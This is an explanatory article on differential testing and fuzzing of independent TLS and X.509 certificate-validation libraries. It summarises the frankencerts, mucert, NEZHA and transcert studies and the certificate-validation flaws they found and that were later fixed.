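# Differential Testing and Fuzzing of Independent Protocol Implementations, and Whether AI Models Can Be Tested the Same Way

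## Protocols, implementations and the missing correct answer

Differential testing finds faults in software by giving the same input to several programs that should behave alike and examining the cases where they differ. It suits software that many organisations have written separately, such as compilers for one programming language or libraries that encrypt internet traffic. The tester does not need to know the correct output in advance, because if an input has only one correct output and two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Researchers have since compared AI models in the same way, often on questions without a reference answer (an output known to be correct, used to check others). It is less clear how much testers can learn from a disagreement between models.

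### Specifications and the programs written from them

A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that computers exchange, and a protocol specification is the document that defines them. Most internet specifications are published in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs), and many RFCs come from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open standards body. RFCs are written mostly in English prose. The capitalised word MUST marks an absolute requirement, SHOULD marks a requirement that an implementer may set aside with good reason, and MAY marks a free choice.

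Two of these documents govern secure connections on the web. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) gives the current rules for TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic against eavesdropping and tampering. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper et al., 2008), which engineers usually cite as RFC 5280, gives the rules for certificates, the signed files a server uses to prove its identity.

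Anyone may write a program from such a document, and many people have. Browser makers, operating system vendors and device manufacturers want code in their own programming language, under a licence they can accept, and small enough for their hardware. Programs written separately from the same specification, without shared code, are called independent implementations. OpenSSL, GnuTLS and Mozilla's NSS are three such TLS libraries. Independent implementations must agree with one another to communicate, and for security they must also agree on what to refuse. Cooper and colleagues explicitly require a program to match the external behaviour of their algorithm for checking certificates, though it need not use the algorithm itself.

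But the duty has gaps. The same document makes support for some certificate features optional and doesn't define what a program should do with certain malformed fields. A specification ambiguity is a point on which the specification allows, or fails to exclude, more than one behaviour. Specifications also contain mistakes. Rescorla clarifies which hash function applies in one kind of retried connection, which the earlier text left unclear, and corrects three length limits, one of which had ruled out an empty list that a server could legitimately send.

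### Judging an output without knowing the right one

A test needs an input and a way to judge whether the output is correct. A computer can produce millions of inputs overnight, but judging the outputs is harder. Testers call a way of judging correctness a test oracle, and they call the difficulty of getting one the oracle problem.

Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) is the classic statement of the problem. It disputed the usual assumption that a tester can always recognise a correct result. One of its examples is a program that totals the assets of a large company. An accountant would immediately reject a total of a few hundred dollars, but a plausible total may be off by thousands, and the accountant has nothing to check it against. Weyuker was writing about programs that were, in the paper's words, "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". Davis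 and Weyuker proposed testing such a program by comparing it with a second version written independently by someone else, which they called a pseudo-oracle.

That idea is one of several in the survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, which sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. The largest group, 317 of them, covers oracles derived from a formal specification. If the rules are written in mathematical notation, a program can check outputs against them. Internet protocols rarely allow this because their rules are in prose, so somebody has to translate them first and may make mistakes.

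A crash is almost always a fault, whatever the program was supposed to do, so recognising one requires no specification. This makes crashes the natural oracle for fuzzing, which means testing a program with large numbers of automatically generated inputs, many of them malformed or unusual. In a famous early study, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990), Miller, Fredriksen and So fed random input to the standard command-line tools of several UNIX versions and crashed between 25 and 33 percent of them on every version. Later work, surveyed in *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), divides fuzzers by how much information about the program they use. A black-box fuzzer uses only the program's inputs and outputs. A grey-box fuzzer also collects some lightweight information from inside the running program, typically which parts of the code each input reached.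 A white-box fuzzer analyses the program's internal logic in detail to find inputs that will make it follow a chosen path.

In security protocols, the crash oracle misses many of the most important bugs. A TLS library that accepts a forged certificate reports success and keeps running, so a fuzzer that checks only for crashes does not detect the failure.

Other oracles use what the tester knows about a program when its correct outputs are unknown. One example is a metamorphic relation, which is a known relation between the outputs for related inputs. Barr and colleagues illustrate this with a program p that computes e^x. Since e^a · e^(−a) = 1, p(0.3) × p(−0.3) should equal 1, and a tester can check that without knowing the correct value of either output. The check is only partial, because a program that computed 2^x by mistake would always pass it.

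When no other check is available, a person has to judge whether the output is correct. People are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes. In an experiment by Staats and colleagues, which the survey reports, participants sorted machine-generated rules about Java programs into correct and incorrect ones, and they judged half of the incorrect rules to be correct.

Differential testing extends the pseudo-oracle to more than two programs. In Barr and colleagues' formulation, the tester runs k implementations on the same input, and m is the size of the largest group that gives the same output. The test passes if m ≥ t, where t is a threshold the tester chooses. Setting t = k requires all the outputs to match, while setting t to k/2, rounded up, is the survey's version of a majority vote.

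The survey also defines two properties of an ideal oracle, soundness (whatever it passes is correct) and completeness (it passes everything that is correct). Requiring all implementations to agree guarantees neither. Implementations that share an error agree and pass, while correct implementations fail if they make different choices where the specification allows it. Most of the practical work in differential testing is coping with these two defects.

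### McKeeman's compilers

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) set out the method under its present name. It drew on several years of testing C compilers, which translate C programs into machine instructions, at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Many companies sold C compilers that nominally followed the same standard, so it was easy to find compilers to compare.

A generator wrote a random C program, and a script sent it to every compiler, on different machines if necessary. Each machine ran the compiled program, and a second script collected the outputs. This script saved the case if Digital's own compiler crashed or never finished, but discarded it if a competitor's compiler did, because the purpose was not to find other companies' bugs. It also saved cases where the compiled program ended abnormally with some compilers but not all, and cases where every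 run finished but the printed results differed, keeping the two kinds in separate folders. It discarded all other cases, which made up nearly the whole set.

Much of the effort went into the inputs. Random characters test little of a compiler, because it rejects them in its first few steps and the rest of its code never runs. McKeeman therefore describes seven levels of input. The lowest is strings of characters. Higher levels include text made of valid C words, programs with correct grammar and, at the top, programs that compile, run, avoid operations the standard leaves undefined, and resemble something a person might write. Each level reached code that the one below did not. Even the crude levels found faults. One compiler could not handle a hexadecimal number with too many leading zeros, and another rejected the legal expression 1==1==1.

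The false alarms arose because the C standard deliberately leaves some results open, such as the result of shifting a number by more bits than it has. The same program may then print different results when compiled by two correct compilers. When Digital's tool found a difference, it rewrote the program with a checking function in place of every arithmetic operator, ran it, and dropped the case if a check failed. The team could build this filter because they could list the operations the standard left undefined. A similar filter is much harder to build for a protocol with hundreds of optional features.

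The surviving programs were 500 to 600 lines of gibberish that no developer would read, so the tool shortened them. It tried 23 kinds of simplification, such as deleting a statement or replacing a constant with 1, and kept each change that left the fault in place. This usually left a few lines of C and took 10,000 compilations or more. In the most memorable case, ten nested parentheses produced a spurious error message, a hundred crashed the compiler, and ten thousand brought down the server it ran on.

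The system found new compiler bugs every day it ran. Most were in competitors' products, but a significant number were in Digital's own. The company's developers did not welcome them, since they already had a backlog of complaints from paying customers and the system was adding to it with programs that no customer would write. McKeeman calls getting the method into use "an even more interesting social challenge" than building it. The Oxford computer scientist Tony Hoare remarked on a visit that one cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time. McKeeman conceded much of this and concluded that the method works best on software that is already in good shape, where a discrepancy is rare enough to attract attention.

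The objection that nobody would write such an input carries less weight for security software. An attacker is precisely the person who would.

### The handshake and the certificate chain

A TLS connection begins with a handshake, an exchange of messages in which the two sides agree on their cryptography and the server proves who it is. As Rescorla describes it for version 1.3, the client opens with a ClientHello listing the protocol versions and algorithms it can use, and the server replies with a ServerHello that picks from the list. These two messages determine the shared keys, and everything after them is encrypted. The server then normally sends its certificate, followed by a signature over the whole handshake, which it can produce only if it holds the private key that matches the certificate. A Finished message from each side confirms that both saw the same exchange. If something fails,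 the connection ends, sometimes with an alert message that gives a reason.

The TLS specification leaves the interpretation of certificates to the designers of the protocols that run on top of TLS. On the web, the rules come mainly from RFC 5280 and the standard it is based on, X.509.

An X.509 certificate links a public key to a name, such as a web address, and a certification authority (CA) vouches for the link by signing the certificate. A client initially trusts only a limited number of authorities, called roots. A root seldom signs a website's certificate directly. It usually signs a certificate for an intermediate authority, which signs either the website's certificate or that of another intermediate. Certificate chain validation is how a program checks whether a certificate leads back to an authority it trusts and may be used for its intended purpose. The algorithm of Cooper and colleagues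 requires that each certificate's issuer match the subject of the certificate above it, that the signatures verify, and that every certificate be within its validity period.

A program must check any extensions in a certificate as well as its signatures and dates. Extensions are extra fields that state what the key is for and limit its use. The issuer marks each one as critical or non-critical. A program must reject a certificate that contains a critical extension it does not recognise. It may ignore a non-critical extension it does not recognise, but must process one it does.

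Two certificate extensions come up often in testing. Basic constraints indicates whether the certificate's owner is a CA and can limit how many intermediate certificates may follow it in the chain. Key usage lists the permitted uses of the key, which can include signing other certificates. If a library skipped the basic constraints check, anyone with an ordinary certificate for a personal website could use its key to sign a certificate for a bank, and the library would find an unbroken chain of valid signatures up to a trusted root.

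### Three libraries and one certificate

For example, a tester might give three independent libraries, A, B and C, the same certificate chain, made up of a website's certificate, an intermediate and a root. The tester must also give them the same date and the same trusted root. Both are inputs to the algorithm, so a library that silently consults its own list of roots is not running the same test. Suppose A and B accept the chain and C rejects it. The list of results, (accept, accept, reject), is the outcome vector for this input, and because its entries differ, the tester has found a discrepancy.

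C may be broken, perhaps because it misreads a date, but it may also be the only correct library of the three. If the intermediate's certificate is version 3 (the current version) and has no basic constraints extension, RFC 5280 forbids using its key to verify signatures on other certificates. In that case C is right, and A and B have the flaw that lets a website owner impersonate a bank.

Now suppose the extension is present and identifies the intermediate as a CA, but the issuer forgot to mark it critical. The rules require the issuer to mark it, but they do not tell validating programs to check for this. They recommend against building such checks into the algorithm, though they allow an application to restrict the chains it accepts. A and B have done what the document describes. C is stricter than the document recommends, and whether that is a fault is debatable.

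Or the intermediate certificate may carry a critical extension for policy mappings, which translates one authority's policies into another's. Support for this extension is optional. If A and B support it and find no problems, they should accept, but if C doesn't support it, C must reject. The three libraries then disagree even though they all conform to the standard.

The outcome vector is identical in all of these cases. It shows that the three programs disagree about this chain and that, if the specification fixes a single answer, either C is wrong or A and B both are. It does not show which, or whether A and B accepted the chain for the same reason. Counting votes adds very little. With three libraries and only two possible results, at least two always agree, so no test can fail the majority threshold in the survey's formula. A vote can only identify the library that disagrees with the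 other two, and in the missing-extension case that library is the one that got it right. To find the root cause, the single flaw or design choice that explains the discrepancy, someone has to inspect the certificate and read the specification.

The tester now has a reason to examine this certificate rather than the million others on which the libraries agreed. Brubaker and colleagues showed in 2014 that selecting certificates this way is very useful for testing certificate validation. But it works only if the libraries differ. If C had also skipped the basic constraints check, all three would have accepted the chain and the tester would have moved on to the next one.

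## Using disagreement to find certificate validation flaws

In 2014, Brubaker, Jana and colleagues gave more than eight million artificial certificates to eight TLS libraries and examined the cases where the libraries' answers differed. They called the certificates frankencerts because they stitched them together from parts of real ones. *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* covers the whole procedure, from making the inputs to finding the faulty line of code.

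Until then the libraries' developers had tested certificate validation with small, hand-made sets of certificates. NSS came with 64 test certificates, GnuTLS with 51, and MatrixSSL, a library for embedded devices, with nine. Most differed only in a few fields, such as the signature algorithm or key size. MatrixSSL had passed FIPS 140-2, the US government's security standard for cryptographic software, but still accepted 15 of the 16 kinds of problem certificate in the study's table of results.

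### Building certificates out of parts

Random bytes almost never form something a library can read as a certificate, so Brubaker and colleagues started from real ones. They scanned the internet, tried to open a secure connection to every machine that listened on port 443 (the usual port for encrypted web traffic), and collected 243,246 different certificates. Almost a quarter had already expired, and 437 had a version number of 4, which does not exist in X.509. The version field counts from zero, so the software that issued them had probably written a 3 to mean version 3.

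The generator then made each frankencert in six steps:

1. It created a blank certificate with a new key pair.
2. It filled in the issuer field with the subject of the certificate one level higher in the chain.
3. For every other basic field, it picked a real certificate at random and copied that field. The dates might come from a bank's certificate and the subject from a router's.
4. It chose a random number of extensions, up to ten. For each, it picked a type at random from all the types in the collection, and then a value at random from the distinct values it had seen for that type.
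5. It reversed each extension's critical flag with a probability of 5 percent.
6. It signed the result with the issuer's key.

The fourth step did a lot to make the certificates strange. The basic constraints extension occurred 161,723 times in the collection but had only 13 distinct values. The generator drew from the distinct values, so it chose each one time in 13, no matter how many certificates contained it. It chose extension types the same way, so an extension that only one obscure device used was as likely to appear as basic constraints. The flag reversals also added up, since a certificate with ten extensions had about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of carrying at least one reversed flag.

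The generator built chains of up to three frankencerts, using each one's key to sign the next. The root of each chain was one of two test authorities, one with a version 1 certificate and the other with a version 3 certificate, and the researchers had configured every library to trust both. They kept the issuer names and signatures correct because if a certificate's issuer doesn't match the subject of the certificate above it, every library stops validating immediately and never reaches the checks that might differ.

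Parts copied from real certificates mostly have sensible values, so the researchers also replaced extension values with random strings. These strings followed the grammar of ASN.1, the notation that defines the layout of a certificate, but meant nothing under X.509. Some had a null character in the middle. Most of the libraries were written in C, where a null character marks the end of text, and a carelessly written program would read only what came before it.

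Testing with only the real certificates in the original collection would have missed 12 of the 16 problems in the table of results. But an attacker can make a certificate that triggers one of them in a few minutes.

### Recording the answers

For each library, Brubaker and colleagues wrote a small client program, following the sample code in the library's documentation as closely as they could, on the assumption that most application developers would do the same. The client connected to a test server, received a chain, and recorded the library's answer, including any error code. A batch of 200 certificates took 25 seconds. At that rate the whole run would have taken about twelve days on one computer, and the researchers split it among three.

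The researchers sorted the certificates that caused disagreement into buckets. Each bucket's label listed the codes that the clients returned, in a fixed order, with 0 for acceptance. If client A accepted a certificate, B rejected it with error 34 and C rejected it with error 1, the script put the certificate into bucket 0-34-1. The label is an outcome vector that contains reasons as well as verdicts. Each bucket held at most 512 certificates, so that a very common disagreement couldn't fill the disk while a rare one went unnoticed.

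The researchers also tested six browsers, which were much slower to run. Firefox and Chrome both used versions of NSS, so their agreement with NSS is weak evidence that NSS was right.

They had planned to include a ninth library, cryptlib, but dropped it when they found that it didn't check certificate chains at all. Its source code had an empty block in place of the check, with a comment that most users outside web browsing "don't go for the commercial CA racket". Including cryptlib would also have complicated the comparison, because a library that accepts everything would have disagreed with the others on nearly every invalid certificate, and most frankencerts are invalid. Chen and Su generated 100,000 frankencerts for *Guided Differential Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (2015) and ran them through nine libraries and browsers. All nine rejected 97,253 of the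 certificates, and no certificate was accepted by all nine.

### From 208 discrepancies to 15 causes

Brubaker and colleagues tested 8,127,600 frankencerts and report that 62,022 of them, about 0.8 percent, caused disagreement. The true number may be higher, because they stored at most 512 certificates per bucket and 62,022 may count only the stored ones. The certificates fell into 208 buckets, and the paper counts each bucket as one distinct discrepancy. The researchers studied all 208 and traced them to 15 root causes.

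One flaw can fill many buckets, so 208 is not a count of flaws. Suppose that library B ignores limits on the length of a chain, while A and C enforce them. A chain that exceeds the limit might produce 25-0-7, meaning that A and C reject it with different codes and B accepts it. If the chain also has a malformed extension that only A examines, and A stops there and returns 13, the chain goes into bucket 13-0-7 instead. A's code has changed, but B is still missing the same check. Frankencerts usually contain several oddities at once, and libraries check things in different orders, so this happens constantly.

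Chen and Su ignored the error codes and recorded only whether each implementation accepted or rejected a certificate, which reduced the 208 discrepancies to nine. Nine is too low a count of flaws, because unrelated flaws can produce the same pattern of verdicts. GnuTLS, CyaSSL and MatrixSSL all ignored limits on which domains an authority may certify, ignored whether an authority's key was allowed to sign certificates, and accepted unknown critical extensions. In each case, these three accepted certificates that every other implementation rejected. Verdicts alone would have grouped the three problems together, and a tester who stopped after explaining one certificate from the group would have missed the other two problems.

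The researchers traced the 208 discrepancies to 15 causes by reading the source code of the libraries that disagreed, for every discrepancy, until they found what made them differ. This work is slow and requires experts, and the need to read source code is the main reason they concentrated on open-source libraries. It also takes some judgement to decide what counts as a separate problem. The table of results has 16 rows for the 15 causes, probably because it divides the checks on chain length into two.

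### Two libraries that trusted version 1 certificates

Version 1, the oldest X.509 certificate format, has no extensions and therefore no basic constraints. Nothing in the certificate shows whether its owner is a certification authority or just runs a website. Cooper and colleagues say that when such a certificate appears as an intermediate, a program must either confirm by other means that it belongs to an authority or reject it. MatrixSSL and GnuTLS both accepted it, for different reasons.

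The fault in MatrixSSL was in a single condition. The code rejected an intermediate certificate if its version field was greater than 1 and its basic constraints did not identify it as an authority. The field counts from zero, so version 3 is stored as 2, and the library skipped the check for versions 1 and 2. A comment above the code correctly explained that basic constraints are available only in version 3 certificates, but the programmer wrongly concluded that earlier versions didn't need the check. A program has to reject an intermediate certificate that can't show its owner is an authority.

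GnuTLS had a sensible policy for version 1 authorities but failed to enforce it. One flag allowed them only as roots, another allowed them anywhere in the chain, and a third forbade them altogether. Only the first was on by default. The idea was that a user might have good reason to trust an old version 1 root, but that the root's customers should not be able to act as authorities themselves.

To enforce this, the function that worked through the chain switched off "roots only" before it examined the certificates that the server had sent. A comment there said that this would keep version 1 certificates out of the chain. The function then called another one to do the checking, and the second function never looked at "roots only". Unless an application had disabled such checks completely, it tested whether the issuer was an authority in two situations:

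- the "forbid" flag was on, or
- the issuer's certificate was not version 1.

By default, "forbid" was off. For a version 1 issuer neither condition held, so GnuTLS skipped the test and accepted the chain. To prevent this, the first function needed to switch "roots only" off and "forbid" on, but it left "forbid" off. Each function looks reasonable on its own, which may explain why the mistake went unnoticed. According to FreeBSD's (2014) notice to its users, the mistake affected GnuTLS from version 2.11.5 onwards.

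A tester can tell from the outcomes that the two faults are separate, because both libraries accepted version 1 certificates as intermediates but they treated version 2 certificates differently. The researchers never found a version 2 certificate on the internet, but they generated some. MatrixSSL accepted them, while GnuTLS rejected them because it runs the test on any certificate that is not version 1.

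The figure of 15 is best read as a count of the kinds of problem, and the number of repairs was larger. One row of the results table, for untrusted version 1 intermediates, covers two unrelated programming errors. Another covers three omissions, one each in GnuTLS, CyaSSL and MatrixSSL, which all failed to check whether an authority's key was allowed to sign certificates.

Both errors let the owner of an ordinary website impersonate a bank, as does skipping the basic constraints check. The attacker needed a version 1 certificate for the website, issued by an authority that the victim's software trusted.

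It is less clear how many people could have done this. Jana (2014), in *SSL certificate validation bugs in GnuTLS*, reported the fault to the project's mailing list on 11 February, and one reader of the list predicted that attackers would exploit it widely. Nikos Mavrogiannopoulos (2014), the GnuTLS maintainer, replied in the same thread that this depended on whether authorities still issued version 1 certificates. The researchers' collection contained 23,698 version 1 certificates, but all except 3,307 were self-signed and therefore useless for the attack. The collection's most common issuers of version 1 certificates had names like "localhost" and "Parallels Panel", or were makers of devices such as television sets, so it is doubtful that many of the certificates led to a root that ordinary software trusted.

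As with the version 1 intermediate, GnuTLS and MatrixSSL accepted another chain that all the other libraries and browsers rejected, but this time the two were right. An authority may limit a lower authority to a path length of zero, which means that no further intermediate may follow it. The researchers tested chains in which the next certificate was the last one but also belonged to an authority. Cooper and colleagues state that the last certificate doesn't count towards the limit and can be a CA certificate, so the chain is valid on this point. Most of the libraries had misread the rule, so a majority vote would have given the wrong verdict here, although it would have given the right one on the version 1 chain. Only GnuTLS had implemented the rule correctly, since MatrixSSL accepted the chain only because it never checked path lengths.

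### Warnings that hid the real problem

A library can reject a bad certificate and still leave its user exposed if it gives the wrong reason, because browsers often let people click past a warning. Somebody probably just forgot to renew a certificate that expired yesterday, but when the issuer is unknown, the user can't know who is at the other end of the connection.

To test this, Brubaker and colleagues made certificates with every combination of three faults: an expired date, an untrusted issuer and the wrong website name. They had a reference answer in this experiment because they had put in the faults themselves and knew what an accurate warning would contain.

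When a certificate had several faults, most of the libraries and browsers reported only one, and some picked the less serious one. If a certificate had expired and also came from an untrusted issuer, NSS returned only the expiry error, so Chrome on Linux and Safari 7 warned users only that the certificate had expired. An attacker running a malicious Wi-Fi access point could exploit this by making a certificate for gmail.com, dated so that it had just expired, so that users would see a routine warning instead of an alarming one. Firefox also relied on NSS but avoided the problem because it used an extra layer of software that could request the complete list of errors.

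Netcraft's *US government aiding spying against itself* described the same weakness in October 2013, a few months before the study appeared. In Netcraft's test, Internet Explorer displayed both errors. The study systematically tested far more products and traced the fault to NSS, where it could affect any application built on the library.

It is unclear how many users would have clicked through the misleading expiry warning. Brubaker and colleagues expected people to do so, since expiry warnings are common and some researchers had advised browser makers to accept recently expired certificates. But they also cite a large field study by Akhawe and Felt, which found that users were less likely to click through an expiry warning than one about an untrusted issuer, possibly because expiry warnings tend to appear on sites that have never caused trouble before. If the same pattern held here, the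 misleading warning might have stopped more people than the accurate one, but it would still have misinformed anyone who relied on it to judge the risk.

### Did the method have no false positives?

The paper states that differential testing "has no false positives", because if one library accepts a certificate and another rejects it, the two must implement X.509 differently. This matters with eight million inputs, since even a small error rate would have produced more false alarms than the researchers could check.

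Differential testing has no false positives only if a positive means any difference between implementations. Most testers are looking for flaws, and by that standard there were false positives, since Brubaker and colleagues call a few of the discrepancies benign. For example, some libraries accepted version 1 certificates that somehow contained correct basic constraints, while others rejected them, and neither choice seemed to create a security problem. In slides with the same title as their paper, the researchers add that some discrepancies might be different interpretations of X.509. They don't say what proportion of the 208 discrepancies were benign.

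In a more awkward example, Jana wrote to GnuTLS that the library ignored limits on path length. Mavrogiannopoulos answered that GnuTLS had supported them for some time and asked which version the team had used. Jana replied that it was 3.1.9, and quoted source code to show that the library read the limit but never enforced it. A day later, in a message quoted in Mavrogiannopoulos's reply, Jana withdrew the finding. The team had tested version 3.1.0, and the quoted code came from that version too. GnuTLS had added the feature in 3.1.4, and 3.1.9 handled the limits correctly. The disagreement between the programs was real, but the testers had mistaken which version of GnuTLS they were running. The published paper lists GnuTLS among the libraries that enforce the limit.

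Some of the remaining differences were deliberate. GnuTLS ignored the key usage extension in a server's certificate, which the paper calls a serious vulnerability. An attacker who stole a company's key for signing software could use it to impersonate the company's website. Mavrogiannopoulos replied that GnuTLS used to check the extension, but people had reported the check as a bug because administrators often filled in the field wrongly and other software accepted the certificates anyway. GnuTLS also accepted unknown critical extensions, because the developers had once feared that a dominant vendor could shut them out by adding its own extension to every certificate. In these cases the comparison had correctly found a departure from the standard, but the two sides disagreed about whether it needed fixing.

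### What the frankencerts missed

On 3 March 2014, less than three weeks after that exchange, GnuTLS released a fix for a different bug. *GnuTLS GNUTLS-SA-2014-2* (Hoger, 2014) explains that the library mishandled certain errors while verifying a certificate, and could therefore accept a crafted certificate that no trusted authority had issued. An attacker did not need a version 1 certificate to exploit it. According to FreeBSD's notice, the bug affected all versions of GnuTLS and was found in an audit for Red Hat, the Linux company. It was arguably the worst flaw in the library, and testing with eight million frankencerts had not found it.

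Brubaker and colleagues explain why. Only a malformed certificate triggered the bug, and they had designed every frankencert to be well-formed so that it would get past the parser and reach the deeper checks. As a result, they never tested how a library handles a parsing failure.

They also note that frankencerts can't reach code that handles extensions absent from the original collection, or code that runs only in certain versions and modes of TLS. The test clients all connected with SSL 3.0, a predecessor of TLS that was already old in 2014. Better inputs could close gaps like these.

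Even with better inputs, differential testing would not detect a mistake that all the libraries make. The study has something close to an example. In a separate check, the researchers presented certificates with 512-bit RSA keys, which are short enough for an attacker to break. All eight libraries accepted them, and Opera was the only browser in that test to give a warning. The researchers noticed this because they had decided to look at key lengths, whereas a script that kept only the certificates on which the libraries disagreed would have discarded these.

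A library may also reject an invalid certificate for the wrong reason, perhaps because it fails on an unusual but harmless field before reaching the real defect. If the other libraries reject the certificate too, the verdicts match and the missing check stays hidden. Comparing the reported errors as well as the verdicts catches some of these cases, but not all, because many libraries return the same general error for everything.

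### What happened to the libraries

The developers fixed much of what the study found. GnuTLS's developers corrected the version 1 fault within a day of Jana's message. MatrixSSL's developers said the library would reject version 1 intermediates and check path lengths starting with the next release, though it still left several other checks to the application. CyaSSL's developers promised that version 3.0.0 would fix every issue, and PolarSSL's developers were working on fixes.

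The study tested software versions that are now out of date, including OpenSSL 1.0.1e, Firefox 20 and Chrome 30, so its tables are not a sound basis for judging current products. Two of the libraries have also been renamed since then. PolarSSL is now Mbed TLS, and CyaSSL is now wolfSSL.

Frankencerts now reveal few of the ways in which TLS libraries disagree. *Hallucinating Certificates* (Paracha, Posluns and colleagues, 2026) compared them with newer test certificates on five libraries, counting only patterns of acceptance and rejection. Of the 32 possible patterns, two are unanimous and the other 30 are disagreements. Frankencerts produced two of the 30, while certificates from a language model produced 26. Repairs since 2014 may account for part of the low figure, but the libraries still disagreed in at least 24 ways that frankencerts missed. Random assembly was inefficient from the start,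 as more than 99 percent of the original frankencerts led to no recorded disagreement.

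## Steering the search towards disagreements

The frankencert generator did not use its own results, so it kept repeating tests that had already shown nothing. Chen and Su measured how quickly extra tests stopped helping by recording which lines of OpenSSL's code ran. About 1,000 frankencerts reached 7,149 lines and 100,000 reached 7,208, so the other 99,000 added only 59 lines.

Much of the waste comes from libraries that stop at a certificate's first defect, and much of the rest comes from repetition. In *Coverage-directed Differential Testing of X.509 Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, Nie, Wan and colleagues (2023) ran 10,000 frankencerts through five libraries and got 434 disagreements on average, but only six different combinations of results. With 30,000 frankencerts, the number of disagreements more than tripled, but there were still only six combinations.

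Later tools choose their inputs based on which code earlier inputs reached, the programs' replies, the programs' source code or the specification.

### Following code coverage

Coverage guidance means keeping and mutating the inputs that make a program run code not reached before. Chen and Su's tool, mucert, applies a loose version of it to a whole set of certificates at once. It starts with 1,006 real certificates and repeats three steps:

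1. It picks one certificate from the set at random and applies one of 37 mutations, such as deleting a field or adding an extension from another certificate.
2. It puts the mutant in the original's place and counts the lines of OpenSSL that the whole set now reaches.
3. If the count has not fallen, it keeps the mutant. If the count has fallen by d lines, it keeps the mutant with a probability of e^(−0.033d), and otherwise restores the original.

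With the constant in this example, mucert would accept a loss of 20 lines about 52 percent of the time and a loss of 30 lines about 37 percent. The rule comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, a family of statistical methods that explore a large space in random steps while favouring its better regions.

To find out whether accepting worse sets helped, Chen and Su built a greedy version of mucert that kept a mutant only if coverage rose. Both versions covered about 7,700 lines of OpenSSL, but only five of the greedy version's 1,006 certificates caused disagreement, with three or four distinct outcome vectors. Mucert's sets contained between 108 and 289 such certificates and gave 17 to 28 vectors. The greedy search stopped changing its certificates once coverage levelled off. Mucert's coverage also levelled off, after about 400 steps, but it went on replacing certificates, and most of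 the disagreements turned up between steps 1,200 and 2,500. So reaching more of OpenSSL's code was not enough by itself to find disagreements. Mutation without any guidance didn't work well either, producing 235 certificates that caused disagreement but only four vectors.

Chen and Su ran these tests on six libraries and three browsers. Their main claim is that 1,000 mucerts found three times as many distinct discrepancies as eight million frankencerts, but the frankencert figure is the nine vectors from the 2014 study, which tested older software. On the same software, the best mucert run found 28 vectors, about twice the 13 found with 100,000 frankencerts. That run took more than 22 hours, although another found 27 vectors in about two hours. Generating the 100,000 frankencerts took six minutes.

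The researchers mainly tested browsers by importing each certificate into the browser's certificate manager and counting an import without warnings as acceptance. Chrome's security team replied that a manual import deliberately skips validation, because the user is choosing to trust the certificate. A disagreement between Chrome and the libraries in this test may therefore not reflect how Chrome checks websites' certificates.

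### Following the programs' differences

Mucert measures coverage only in OpenSSL, so if a certificate takes an unusual path through GnuTLS, that path doesn't count. In *NEZHA*, Petsios, Tang and colleagues (2017) proposed looking at all the programs together and keeping any input that produced a new combination of behaviours. They called the number of such combinations δ-diversity.

Their example has two programs that check a file's version number. Program A accepts even numbers from 1 to 7 and checks for odd numbers first. Program B accepts even numbers from 3 to 7 and checks the range first. They disagree only about version 2. Suppose that the tester starts with files of versions 7, 0 and 1:

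| Version | Program A | Program B | Reaches new code | New combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | rejects as odd | rejects as odd | yes | yes |
| 0 | rejects as out of range | rejects as out of range | yes | yes |
| 1 | rejects as odd | rejects as out of range | no | yes |
| 2 | accepts | rejects as out of range | yes | yes |

A coverage-guided fuzzer discards version 1 because other inputs have already reached all the code that version 1 exercises. NEZHA keeps it because the two programs have not given this pair of answers before. Adding 1 to it then produces version 2, which exposes the disagreement.

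In each step, NEZHA picks an input from its pool, makes up to five random changes to its bytes and runs the result through every program. If the programs' combination of behaviours is new, NEZHA adds the changed input to the pool. If at least one program accepts the input and another rejects it, NEZHA also logs a discrepancy. A combination can consist of the code that each program ran or only the error codes that they returned. Using only error codes requires no access to the programs' internals, so it also works on closed-source software.

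Petsios and colleagues used NEZHA to test OpenSSL, LibreSSL, BoringSSL, wolfSSL, mbed TLS and GnuTLS. They began with 100 groups of 1,000 real certificates, none of which caused disagreement, and ran 100,000 steps on each group. NEZHA, guided by error codes, found 521 distinct discrepancies, while ten million frankencerts exposed 10 and mucert found 19.

Byte changes alone found no discrepancies, so all of NEZHA's success depended on choosing which inputs to keep. δ-diversity accounts for only part of the 52-fold lead over frankencerts. NEZHA found 400 discrepancies when it used ordinary coverage, summed over all six libraries, instead of δ-diversity. With δ-diversity, it found 30 percent more.

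The version guided by error codes also needs programs that give detailed replies. In a test on OpenSSL, LibreSSL and BoringSSL, the researchers limited how many error codes the libraries could return. NEZHA found far fewer discrepancies with a limit of 32 codes, and none with a limit of 16. When there are few possible replies, the combinations soon run out, and almost no new input is added to the pool.

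NEZHA found a bug in how LibreSSL read certificate dates. These dates can have a two-digit or a four-digit year, and a tag indicates which. LibreSSL ignored the tag and inferred the format from the date's length. It therefore read 201201010101Z as 1 December 2020, while other libraries read it as 1 January 2012. As a result, LibreSSL could accept a certificate that had expired years earlier.

NEZHA did not make the older tools redundant, because it missed three of the ten discrepancies that frankencerts found and 15 of the 19 that mucert found. Petsios and colleagues attribute this to NEZHA's mutations, which take no account of certificate fields and so can't move an extension from one certificate to another except by chance.

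### Choosing which certificate to mutate

Nie and colleagues returned to coverage of OpenSSL in their tool, transcert, but used it to decide which certificates were worth mutating. They grouped certificates that reached the same numbers of statements and branches, and treated each group as a point on a graph. When a mutation turns a certificate at point u into one at point v, transcert draws an arrow from u to v. The potential of a point is

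potential(u) = (number of different arrows leaving u) / (number of mutations tried from u).

If 10 mutations from one point led to 8 different points, its potential is 0.8. If 100 mutations from another led to 12 different points, its potential is 0.12. At each step, transcert picks a point, favouring those with high potential, mutates one of its certificates, runs the mutant on OpenSSL and updates this coverage transfer graph.

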